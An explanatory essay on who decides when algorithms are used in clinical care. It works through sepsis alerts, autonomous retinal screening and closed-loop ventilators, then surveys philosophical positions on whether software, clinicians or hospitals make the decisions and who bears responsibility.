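# Who makes the decision when AI is used in clinical care

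## How algorithms enter clinical care, and what "decision" can mean

A clinical algorithm is a procedure that turns data about a patient into an output, such as a risk score, a recommendation or a machine setting. Some algorithms are fixed rules that a nurse could work through on paper. In machine learning, software derives the procedure from the records of earlier patients. Algorithms made this way are usually what people mean by "AI" in medicine. Hospitals used fixed rules first. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) described rule-based software as already widespread, with most of its effect in safe prescribing, guideline adherence and simple risk scores. Most of the machine-learning research it reviewed was aimed at diagnosis.

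People often say that such a system "decided" on a diagnosis, a dose or a discharge. Others object that hospitals and clinicians decide, using the algorithm as a tool. Sometimes the two sides are thinking of different systems, and sometimes they mean different things by "decide" when discussing the same one. The differences between systems are easier to see with an imaginary patient, a 66-year-old woman with diabetes who comes into hospital with pneumonia.

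### A score that alerts a nurse

The ward staff worry about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment works best early, but staff often recognise the condition late. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert designed for a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Suppose the ward uses this alert. The software contains no machine learning. It reads the vital signs in the patient's record and gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. It produces an alert when a patient gets two points within twelve hours.

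The nurse at the bedside then sees a message with instructions to tell the medical team and record that a physician has been notified. When a physician opens the patient's file, a second message prompts the physician to assess her and answer yes or no to whether her condition fits sepsis. Answering "yes" silences the alert for 24 hours, and "no" silences it for 12. The physician can also click "remind me later", and the message then returns the next time a physician opens the file. The medical team decides how to treat the patient.

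Nothing in this chain reaches the patient until a person acts, so it is an open loop. (Engineers often use the term more narrowly, for control without feedback.) The software is decision support, meaning that its output goes to a clinician, who chooses what to do. The alert can still matter a good deal. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reported fewer deaths in hospital with the alert than without it in the trial. Clinicians were also more likely to test blood lactate, a marker of how sick a septic patient is, and to order intravenous fluids.

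Machine-learning versions work in much the same way. The Epic Sepsis Model, from a large American supplier of electronic records, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, each health system picks the score at which an alert appears, and the alert is meant to prompt the clinician to consider treatment.

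That cut-off is a choice. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one system would need a cut-off of 14 and another would need 37, so a score of 30 would set off an alert in the first but not in the second. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so a 30 does not mean quite the same thing in both. At these cut-offs, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged visits involved sepsis, so a clinician who treated every alert as a diagnosis would be wrong most of the time.

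Regulators write this division of labour into the terms on which products are cleared. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared sepsis software from Bayesian Health that uses 115 items in the patient's record and displays a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High". Under the clearance, clinicians should not use the flag alone to judge whether a patient has sepsis, and the software does not control any life-supporting device.

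### A finding that nobody rechecks

The patient recovers, and some months later goes to her family doctor for a diabetes check. Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The practice photographs her retinas and uploads the pictures to a program called IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore. If the pictures are good enough, the program returns one of two results, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. It reports either that she has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she does not and should be retested in 12 months.

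In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy without a clinician having to look at the pictures or check the result. The University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018) called it the first medical device to do this with AI. The maker's announcement, Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore (formerly known as IDx-DR) for automated detection*, adds that the report includes care instructions and arrives while the patient is still in the office.

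"Autonomous" here means that the finding takes effect without a clinician confirming it. Somebody still takes the photographs, the family doctor passes on the result, and an eye specialist examines any patient with a positive result before treatment. After a negative result, quite possibly nobody examines the patient's retinas for a year unless she notices a problem with her sight.

### A device that changes the treatment

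The next winter the pneumonia returns, worse, and she needs a ventilator in intensive care. On some ventilators, a clinician sets the oxygen level by hand and adjusts it as her condition changes. Others can make some of these adjustments themselves in a closed loop, which means the device measures the patient, changes the treatment and measures again without a person acting in each cycle.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance document for manufacturers, is the fullest official account of how such devices work. It defines a closed-loop device as one that uses feedback from a sensor on the patient to automatically adjust or maintain a bodily variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance. Its examples include ventilators, insulin pumps, anaesthesia machines and devices that warm or cool the body.

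A clinician enters a target for the patient's oxygen saturation (the share of her blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen), say 92 to 96 per cent. A sensor clipped to her finger estimates the current value. The controller, which the FDA calls the control algorithm, compares that value with the target and works out the next setting. An actuator, the part of the ventilator that mixes the gas, delivers it. If the reading drops to 89, the controller raises the oxygen setting, and the sensor picks up the response of her lungs and blood. The FDA draws the patient as one of the blocks in the loop because the loop depends on how her body reacts. Turning her onto her side or giving her another drug can change that reaction, and manufacturers have to plan for it.

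None of this requires AI, since a manufacturer can build a controller from a mathematical model of the body or from a table of rules taken from clinical guidelines. Even a fixed table can have different effects when a machine applies it. The FDA gives the example of a clinical study in which staff used a table to adjust an infusion once an hour, while a device applies the same table far more often. The manufacturer then has to consider how the more frequent adjustments affect the patient. The FDA made no specific recommendations for controllers that use machine learning, but asked manufacturers to discuss their designs with the agency.

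People still choose the patient and usually the target, and they take over when something goes wrong. If the device detects a fault, it stops normal operation and switches to a fallback mode. The FDA doesn't assume that a clinician will set the target, and asks manufacturers to state whether the device will determine the appropriate level itself.

Canada's *Medical Devices Regulations* (1998), which the federal department Health Canada applies, define a closed-loop system as one that enables a device to "sense, interpret and treat a medical condition without human intervention". Unlike the FDA's definition, this one depends on the absence of human intervention rather than on feedback and a variable to control. An implanted defibrillator that recognises a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a single shock plainly fits the Canadian definition, but it is debatable whether a single shock "adjusts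 or maintains" a variable, as the FDA's requires. The Canadian definition leaves open whether a clinician setting a target counts as human intervention. Presumably it does not count, because otherwise hardly any ventilator would qualify.

The Canadian government sorts medical devices into four classes by risk, with Class IV the highest. A device that gives drugs or energy in a potentially hazardous way normally falls into Class III, but it moves up to Class IV if it also controls the patient's treatment through a closed loop.

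### "Autonomous" and "closed loop" are different things

A system can be autonomous without being closed-loop, although both terms suggest that no person intervenes. The retinal program is autonomous but has no loop. It takes in pictures, returns one finding and stops, and it cannot register whether the patient saw a specialist or whether her eyes got better. The ventilator is closed-loop because it acts, measures the effect of its action and acts again.

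The sepsis score is the unusual case. In this report's terms its loop is open, because the score affects treatment only if a nurse and a physician act on it. It is still part of a loop in a sense, since treatment changes the patient's vital signs, which change the next score.

Challen and colleagues wrote in January 2019 that autonomous systems were a "long way off practical implementation in medicine", although the FDA had authorised the retinal program nine months earlier. They had in mind software that keeps learning and acts continuously in pursuit of a goal. They imagined a future in which AI algorithms directly controlled insulin pumps and ventilators, and they listed ways this could go wrong. For example, an autonomous ventilator might keep a patient's oxygen up in the short term but cause lasting damage to the lungs. Their forecast concerned AI controllers. Regulators were already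 dealing with closed loops that used simpler controllers, and the FDA had held a public workshop on them in 2015.

### Four stages of automation

So "is it automated?" is too coarse a question, since any of these systems automates some of the work and leaves the rest to people. Researchers who study how people work with machines have a standard way of dividing it up. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage separately, anywhere from not at all to completely. The patient's three encounters come out like this:

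| Stage | Sepsis alert | Retinal program | Self-adjusting ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff and monitors record vital signs; software reads the record | Staff photograph the retinas | Sensor |
| Analysing it | Software works out the score | Software | Controller |
| Selecting an action | Physician | Software: refer, or retest in 12 months | Controller, within the target |
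| Carrying it out | Nurses and physicians | Family doctor and patient | Actuator |

The systems do not fit neatly into the table's stages. A sepsis score is analysis, but an alert that fires at a cut-off comes close to selecting an action, because it interrupts the physician about one patient rather than another. The retinal program's output combines two stages, since "more than mild retinopathy" is an analysis and "see a specialist" is an action. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned against assuming that automation only removes human work. It changes the work that people still do, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine.

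Their third stage has "decision" in its name, and in their scheme a machine can perform it. Regulators and journalists use the word similarly. Retinal Physician called the retinal program's output a "screening decision", and the FDA wrote of closed-loop devices "executing therapeutic decisions" with varying user involvement. This technical usage is established, but it does not fully settle who makes the decision, because the ordinary word "decide" covers at least three different things.

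### Three meanings of "decide"

In the weakest sense, to decide is to select one option from several. The retinal program returns one of two results, and the ventilator's controller raises the oxygen, lowers it or leaves it alone. In this sense, an algorithm decides whenever its output depends on its input and could have been different. People talk about chess programs this way without confusing anyone. But the definition is broad enough to include a coin-sorting machine, which selects a slot for every coin, and few people would say that it decides anything.

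In a fuller sense, deciding means forming an intention for reasons. Suppose the physician opens the sepsis message and clicks "no" because the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, which explains the fast breathing, and her blood pressure is always low. The physician has weighed the reasons, chosen what to do and could explain why. Deciding in this sense requires something like beliefs and aims. Philosophers disagree about whether any software has these, and the answer may differ between a three-point checklist and a large learned model.

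The last meaning has less to do with thinking than with having the authority to settle a matter and having to answer for how it is settled. A court decides a case in this sense, and a hospital board decides a budget. We can identify who decided by asking who could have overruled the outcome and who has to explain it if it goes badly. Organisations can also decide in this sense, as a health system does when it sets the score at which the sepsis alert appears.

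In everyday clinical work, the same person usually does all three, which is probably why the word "decision" covers them all. A consultant picks the antibiotic, has reasons for it and answers for the choice. But a person can do one without the others, even when no computer is involved. A medical student may choose a dose for good reasons but have no authority to order it. A head of department may sign off a protocol after barely reading it and then answer for what happens to hundreds of patients, without having selected anything for any individual patient.

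Suppose the ventilator raises the patient's oxygen at three in the morning, with nobody at the bedside. By the thinnest meaning, the controller decided to do so. By the second, it decided only if a controller can have reasons of its own, and anyone who claims it can would have to explain what those reasons are. By the third, the answer depends on who was entitled to set the target, who could have switched off the automatic mode, and whom the hospital or a court would ask to explain.

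## The view that hospitals and clinicians decide and algorithms are their tools

Many people would say that the ventilator's controller only calculated a number at three in the morning, and that the decision was made by the people who chose the machine, set the oxygen target and left the automatic mode on. Writers of professional guidance often assume this. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students*, from February 2026, lists attitudes students should learn, including that AI tools are only aids and that physicians bear ultimate responsibility for AI-assisted decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a June 2026 paper on disputes over whether a treatment is still worth giving, recommends AI as an aid to discussion but leaves final responsibility to doctors or courts.

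At its strongest, the argument for this view goes like this:

1. Deciding means settling what to do for reasons, and being answerable for it, so that others can ask for those reasons and expect a reply.
2. The software that hospitals use has no intentions, and nobody can call it to account.
3. People choose the system, the job it does, the cut-off or target it works to, and what happens to the patient after it produces an output.
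4. So the decisions are theirs, and the software is a tool for carrying them out.

This definition excludes the weakest sense of "decide", in which even a coin-sorting machine decides. The claim about what people choose is the easiest to check, and critics of the view can mostly accept it. They are more likely to question whether deciding requires being answerable, and whether people's earlier choices cover everything the software later does.

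### Choices that people make in advance

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science and philosophy at the University of Wyoming, argues against calling a computer a decision-maker. In *Articulation of Decision Responsibility* (2018), she wrote that a program "implements decisions made elsewhere". One example is COMPAS, software that scores criminal offenders. Staff at the company that makes it chose the factors and their weights in advance, and those weights produce a higher number for offender B than for offender D. Hill considers it shorthand to say that COMPAS "decides" that B is more likely to commit another crime.

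Hill then takes up programs that seem hard to translate this way. A program's conditions can be so tangled that its programmers don't know what it will do, but the result still follows from what they wrote. Nobody may have foreseen a sudden crash that share-trading programs contributed to, but somebody had decided that it made sense to sell a share once it lost a certain percentage of its value. Deep learning is a harder case because the software adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match a set of examples, and nobody can read a rule from the resulting weights. Hill answers that the designers still chose which inputs should go with which outputs. Even if the examples have no labels, somebody planned to look for regularities already in the data.

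The translation works for the sepsis alert in the Saudi trial. "The system decided that she was at risk" becomes "the designers gave one point for fast breathing and one for low blood pressure, chose two points as the trigger, and she had both". It works less well for a learned model. People chose the records the model learned from and the outcome it predicts, but quite possibly nobody chose how much a slightly low platelet count should matter in a 66-year-old with diabetes. They planned to look for a pattern but didn't choose which one the model would find. So Hill has a good case that every output depends on human choices, but that is a weaker claim than saying a person chose the output.

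In a follow-up post, Hill separates the procedure from the product built around it. People who complain about a biased algorithm usually mean the whole product, including the data, the features, the label on the result and the way an organisation acts on it. Those parts are "up to people", while the procedure itself is no more prejudiced than a can opener. Hill is worried partly because the people who develop, sell and deploy programs can use talk of programs that judge as an excuse, which philosophers call agency laundering.

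Bob Williamson, a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen, makes a similar point in *AI as Mediator* (2021). Williamson imagines someone who adopts a rule to take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30 per cent, and then checks the phone each morning and follows the rule. If they get soaked on a day with a 20 per cent forecast, they are responsible, because they chose the rule and its risk. An explicit rule also has the advantage over a hunch that people can check how well it performs. For more serious uses of AI, Williamson wants people to trace the chain back to whoever commissioned the system. However, Williamson also describes adopting the rule as delegating "the final decision to a machine", which suggests that the machine still decides something.

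### What a hospital settles when it picks a cut-off

A sepsis score shows how much a rule like this can settle. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, and must choose between two cut-offs for the same software. At the lower cut-off, the software flags 80 per cent of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). At the higher cut-off, the sensitivity is 60 per cent and the specificity is 96 per cent.

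| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alerts, out of 950 patients without sepsis | 95 | 38 |
| Total alerts | 135 | 68 |

Moving to the lower cut-off catches ten more cases and produces 57 more false alerts, or 5.7 for each extra case. The software cannot determine whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how much harm a late diagnosis does, how many nurses are on duty and how soon they would start to ignore the alerts. If clearing a false alert takes ten minutes of staff time, clearing the extra 57 takes nine and a half hours. A hospital that picks the lower cut-off has judged, knowingly or not, that catching one more case justifies at least 5.7 false alerts.

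Choosing a cut-off is a decision about patients' care, and people at the hospital make it. If a hospital picks the higher of two cut-offs and a patient with sepsis scores between them, saying "the algorithm missed her" leaves out the hospital's part in what happened.

But the choice of cut-off affects only the 67 patients whose scores fall between the two. Another 68 patients would set off an alert at either cut-off, and 865 at neither. The score separates those two groups. The hospital chose to use this score, and could have bought a different one or none, but it did not choose which of these 933 patients would score high and which low.

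### Advice and decisions in the dispute over Watson

Choosing a cancer treatment depends even more on values, because patients want different things. In 2019 two bioethicists, Rosalind McDougall and Ezio Di Nucci, debated IBM's Watson for Oncology in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Watson, which IBM developed with oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time that patients live without the cancer returning. It extracted details from the patient's record, the doctor checked them, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended).

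McDougall thought that this threatened shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together based on the patient's values. Watson's ranking reflected the same values for every patient, and doctors and patients might not notice that it involved value judgments at all. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer would rather have a few good months at home than a longer life with repeated chemotherapy, but Watson lists chemotherapy first, in green. She can still refuse it, but she has to argue against the recommended option. McDougall wanted patients' values to shape the list from the start.

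In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that delegating advice to Watson, such as finding evidence that a doctor could not have gathered in time, is different from delegating the decision itself. Doctors who use Watson as intended delegate only the advice, and then decide together with the patient. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to involve the patient in the decision, but not in preparing the evidence. Di Nucci added that doctors have always been able to push patients towards an option by how they present it, so Watson did not create this danger.

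Di Nucci's two other objections are weaker. One is that Watson is machine learning and therefore not AI, but most people use "AI" to include machine learning. The other is that systems like Watson are particularly well suited to taking each patient's values into account. This is hard to reconcile with the end of the article, where Di Nucci worries that including those values could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

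McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, rejected Di Nucci's description of the argument as techno-apocalyptic. McDougall held that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making. This position doesn't require Watson to decide anything, so Di Nucci can be right that the oncologist and the patient make the final choice and still not have answered the worry about those risks. A ranked list of treatments is more than evidence, because somebody has to choose the ranking criteria. For Watson, people at IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering presumably chose them. Defenders of the tool view are therefore right that people made the decisions, but some of those people never met the patient.

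In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) suggested testing how much this matters by measuring value-congruence, which is how well patients' choices fit what they care about. Researchers already use this measure to evaluate patient decision aids, such as leaflets that explain the options, and could use it to evaluate Watson.

Di Nucci later drew the line between advice and decision less sharply. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, pointed out that Watson supports a decision partly by working out its own solution. Doctors could therefore give it very little say, "full control over the decision" about what to recommend, or anything in between. They added that a hospital might use Watson because it chooses better than oncologists do or because it saves oncologists' time, but they thought only the first reason could justify handing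 over the decision about a patient's cancer treatment.

IBM's marketing appealed to both reasons. On saving time, it said that Watson agreed with physicians in the vast majority of cases, so experts could concentrate on delivering care. In a study in Thailand the agreement was 83 per cent, but the researchers counted a case as agreement if the experts' choice appeared anywhere among Watson's green or amber options. The pitch is also odd because some of the time Watson saves an oncologist presumably comes from the oncologist thinking less about which treatment to choose, which is part of making the decision.

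### Whether software can answer for anything

Di Nucci said in an interview, DataEthics' *Bioethics Professor*, that people can delegate some control to machines but should not delegate responsibility, because machines are not responsible. Verdicchio and Perin's *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022) explains in detail why machines are not responsible.

Verdicchio and Perin think that human choices, like the behavior of software, result from earlier causes that people don't control, so they don't base responsibility on freedom from such causes. They are compatibilists, meaning they think a person can be responsible for a choice that earlier causes produced, as long as the person can deliberate normally and respond to rules and sanctions. But they point out that a robot can also act without anything outside forcing it, which raises the question of why it isn't just as responsible as a person.

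Verdicchio and Perin answer that robots lack sentience, by which they mean awareness of one's own capacity to decide. A surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel can recognise the act as "one's own" and take responsibility for it, and colleagues can recognise it as the surgeon's too. Software cannot do this, however independently it operates. Blaming it would communicate nothing to society, because nobody would regard the mistake as the system's own. People can still suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, which Verdicchio and Perin compare to the security measures that courts impose on dangerous offenders who are too mentally ill to be responsible for what they did.

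That comparison points to a gap in the case for the tool view. A confused patient who pulls out a drip may well have decided to do it, although nobody would hold the patient responsible. So software might still decide even if it can't be responsible. Verdicchio and Perin argue only about responsibility, and at one point they write of "the decision taken by the AI system". To conclude that software doesn't decide, a defender of the tool view has to make answerability part of what "deciding" means. That is a choice about how to use the word, but it is reasonable in a hospital, because someone who asks "who made this decision?" usually wants to find a person who can explain it.

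In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Giubilini (2025) argues that people borrowed "learning", "memory" and "intelligence" from descriptions of humans, and that these words cause confusion when people forget they are metaphors. Giubilini allows that medical AI may make decisions "in a specific sense", but calls this decision-making sui generis (of its own kind). The tools have no intentions that express a system of values, and they cannot feel ashamed or suffer punishment.

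Giubilini argues that a doctor can be responsible for a result, in the sense of owing the patient an explanation, even when nobody could have known how the software reached it. In his example, an algorithm misses a skin cancer. The doctor who relied on it may not deserve blame, particularly if the algorithm is better at finding skin cancer than doctors are, but still has to explain the decision to the patient. "I used the more accurate method" might be a good explanation. Giubilini draws on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to prevent it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own therefore owes the family an explanation. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase they had no reason to expect behind it does not, because people have no general obligation to guard against breaking vases.

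Giubilini limits this account to cases in which a person makes the final decision. If a health system left that decision to software, Giubilini thinks there might well be a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a resulting harm. A negative result from the retinal program comes close to leaving the decision to software, since the family doctor passes the result on without looking at the pictures.

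*Responsibility Beyond the Black Box* (Große, 2026), a medical student's commentary on Giubilini, argues that responsibility can extend beyond the physician to the system. A supervising cardiologist had remarked that Große might be among the last students to properly learn to listen to a heart with a stethoscope, because AI would take over. If an AI stethoscope misclassifies a murmur, Große thinks the physician must be able to justify relying on it, and can do so by citing evidence that it works, without understanding its code. But if universities stop teaching the skill, Große holds the system that made that choice accountable for the resulting risks. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that responsibility ultimately stayed with them, although they had no control over how the tools were designed.

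### Whether a hospital can decide

If institutions bear some of the responsibility, it matters whether they can decide anything. People often say "the hospital decided", even though a hospital has no brain and feels nothing. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known defence of taking this literally. According to a review of their 2011 book *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that group agents are real and, in a functional sense, cannot be reduced to their individual members and those members' beliefs and preferences.

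Their argument draws on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a three-person committee sets the sepsis cut-off. The members agree that the hospital should lower the cut-off if, and only if, it misses too many patients and the wards have enough nurses for the extra alerts.

| | Misses too many? | Enough nurses? | Lower the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
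| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. The committee can resolve this by voting on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. It then lowers the cut-off, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Its position is no longer just what most of its members think, and for List and Pettit an organisation that forms and acts on attitudes in this way can be an agent. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some such organisations can also bear responsibility beyond that of their members. This could help assign responsibility when many people together cause a harm and no individual is responsible enough for it.

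Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that this overlooks strategic voting by members. Ben wants the cut-off to stay where it is and can see that the new procedure will lower it. So he votes that the present cut-off doesn't miss too many patients, although he thinks it does. That condition now fails by two votes to one, and the cut-off stays. According to the minutes, the committee is satisfied with the number of missed cases, although two of its three members are not. Anyone who treats this as the committee's belief will misunderstand what happened, because the cut-off stayed as a result of Ben's strategic vote. Moen concludes that we should stop using group agents to explain social events.

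A defender of the tool view can accept either answer. If Moen is right, "the hospital decided" is shorthand for what Asha, Ben and Carla did under the hospital's rules, and an investigator can identify them. If List and Pettit are right, "the hospital decided" can be literally true.

List and Pettit count an organisation as an agent because of how it works, whether or not it feels anything. But anyone who says on this basis that hospitals literally decide can't also argue that software doesn't decide because it isn't sentient. List (2021) drew a parallel between organisations and AI, and tentatively defended the idea that AI systems might also qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. Those who hold that hospitals decide and algorithms are tools do better to point to practical differences, since a hospital, unlike a sepsis score, has staff who can explain its choices, money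 to pay compensation and the power to change its policy after a mistake.

### Whether any machine could decide

Those differences reflect today's arrangements and could change. *Algorithms Don't Make Decisions!* (2020) goes further and argues that computation can never make a decision. One objection is that if no machine could ever count as deciding, whatever it did, then it is pointless to examine what any particular system does, and the view starts to look like a stipulation about the word "decision."

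Hill argues in part that a program never makes a choice that its code did not determine. But if earlier causes rule out deciding, physicians may not decide either, since what happens in their brains presumably has earlier causes too. Verdicchio and Perin's version is better on this point because it accepts that human choices have causes. Hill's appeal to the designers has a similar weakness. A junior doctor's teachers chose the cases the doctor learned from and marked the answers, but nobody thinks the teachers make the doctor's diagnoses ten years later.

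Hill could reply that the junior doctor understands what a diagnosis is for and can depart from the training when there is a reason to. That seems right, but it is a different argument, based on understanding and responding to reasons, and a machine might conceivably do both. Verdicchio and Perin's requirement of sentience likewise would not exclude a sentient machine.

Defenders of this view do best to claim only that the systems now in clinical use don't decide, and to say what would count as evidence that one did. They then need to check the claim for each kind of system. It is safe for a checklist that adds up three points, but it needs more argument for a large language model that reads a patient's notes, recommends a treatment and gives reasons when a doctor asks, because defenders have to explain why giving reasons isn't the same as having them.

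### A patient whom nobody considered

The other main objection is that the people who supposedly decide may never have considered the patient. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has sepsis, but her score is 25 and the ward's cut-off is 30, so no alert appears. The night staff are busy with patients who did set off alerts, and nobody assesses her until morning. It sounds wrong to say that the hospital decided not to treat her, because the committee picked the cut-off two years ago and had never heard of her.

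She may also have depended on choices by many people outside the hospital. Verdicchio and Perin give the example of software that measures the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, and flags abnormal ones. If the software classifies an abnormal brain as normal, the scanner or the program that cleans up the images may have malfunctioned. Scaling the scan to match a standard atlas of the brain may have hidden the abnormality, the researchers' geometric model may have left out the feature that mattered, or the classifier may be faulty. With deep learning, the people who set up the network and those who supplied its training data may also have contributed to the error. Verdicchio and Perin use this example to criticise schemes that divide liability between "the clinician" and "the AI developer". It also strengthens the objection, because most of these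 people made choices that affected the patient without considering her.

A defender of this view can answer that deciding by rule is still deciding. A government that sets a speed limit decides how fast strangers may drive, and Williamson's umbrella owner decided about future mornings. This answer is correct but incomplete. The hospital did decide that a score of 25 would not set off an alert, and it could have known that some patients with sepsis would score that low. The hospital that picked the higher cut-off for its 1,000 patients accepted 20 missed cases instead of ten, but it did not know which patients they would be.

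The defender might add that the hospital must answer for what happened whether or not anyone considered her, because it had an obligation to care for her and its choice of cut-off contributed to the delay. That is also true, but the hospital can owe an explanation for something it did not decide, just as the lorry driver owes the family an explanation without having decided to hit the child.

So the defender can claim only that the hospital chose a rule, the software applied it, and nobody decided that this woman did not need antibiotics. This doesn't excuse the hospital. If it let the alert determine whom the night staff assessed, it could have foreseen that nobody would consider some patients with low scores. But if her family asks which doctor decided against antibiotics, the accurate answer is that no doctor did, and the hospital then has to explain why it relied on an alert that was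 bound to miss some patients with sepsis.

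## The view that some AI systems do make decisions

If no doctor decided against antibiotics for the woman who scored 25, the software may have. Defenders of the tool view disagree, but their opponents think that view leaves out a decision. Something identified her as a patient who could wait, and the obvious candidate is the model that produced her score.

Their functional account defines deciding by what a system does, not by what it is made of. Software makes a decision about a patient if it uses facts about her to select among real alternatives for her, and no person settled beforehand how those facts would lead to that selection. The software does not have to be conscious or open to blame.

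The condition about what people settled beforehand mostly determines which systems count as making decisions. It excludes the coin-sorting machine, because a designer chose a slot for each size of coin, and the Saudi sepsis alert, because its designers chose the vital signs, the points and the trigger. It includes a model that learned from thousands of records how much a slightly low platelet count should matter.

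The functional claim is best read as saying that software decides where it applies a rule that no person chose. "Settled" can't just mean "foreseen", because nobody foresees what a pocket calculator will display for 48,731 times 6,094, yet it would be silly to say that the calculator decided on the answer when people chose the rule for multiplying. "Settled" can't mean "determined" either, because once training ends, a model's weights may determine its output for every future patient, although no person picked the rule in those weights.

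That makes deciding a matter of degree, because people choose some parts of a learned system and not others. If a learned model produced the woman's score, the committee decided what would happen to patients who scored 25, and the software decided that she was one of them.

### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, supplied some of the philosophy behind this view. They proposed three guidelines for deciding whether software counts as an agent without first settling whether it has beliefs or feelings. An agent is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Under what they call "mind-less morality", an agent whose actions can do good or harm can be a moral agent, even without free will, mental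 states or responsibility.

Whether something meets the guidelines depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. For example, a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie described in 1961 plays noughts and crosses using a matchbox for each position, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to pick each move, then removes beads after a defeat and adds some after a win. An observer sees no learning in a single game, but over a long series the play improves, so the machine looks adaptable. Someone who opens the boxes finds one unchanging procedure for adding and removing beads, and at that level the machine doesn't adapt.

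By this reasoning, a nurse who sees only a program's scores and an engineer who can read its code may disagree about whether the program is an agent without either being mistaken. A critic could object that this makes agency a product of the observer's ignorance. But people describe each other in the same way. Colleagues who know nothing about what a surgeon's neurons were doing still say that the surgeon decided to operate, and a full account of the neurons would not show that the colleagues were wrong.

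The guidelines don't fit the medical examples well. The retinal program does nothing until someone uploads pictures, so it isn't autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, although regulators call it autonomous. It isn't adaptable either if its maker leaves the software unchanged. Yet it selects between a referral and a year's wait. Anyone who thinks the program decides has to drop two of the three guidelines and keep the more basic idea that acting doesn't require a mind. Floridi and Sanders also apply that idea to animals. When a search dog saves someone buried under rubble, the rescue is the dog's doing even if the dog thinks it is playing a game.

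They also say that an agent is morally good if all its actions stay within a set threshold, and evil if any action crosses it. By this definition, an adaptable dosing system that once let a patient's blood pressure fall too far would be evil. Most hospital engineers would just call it faulty, and the functional account of deciding doesn't require calling it evil.

### Machines that change their own rules

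*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) replied to Floridi and Sanders by using their levels of abstraction to highlight differences between people and computers. It also examined whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias had already argued that this could happen.

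Matthias starts with ordinary machines. Users learn what a machine will do from its operating manual, which may be just common knowledge, and so take over control of it from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Both judgements assume that somebody could have known what the candle would do.

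Machines that learn while they work do not fit this arrangement, because they can change the rules they follow after they leave the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the results. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system learns to leave idle lifts waiting there, and it has to unlearn this afterwards. Because it learns by trial and error, the designer has to accept some errors. The system might strand an executive for half an hour, and the company might lose a lot of money because of the missed meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible. Matthias also describes these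 machines as making decisions, writing that when a learning vehicle on Mars drives into a hole, the control software took the decision.

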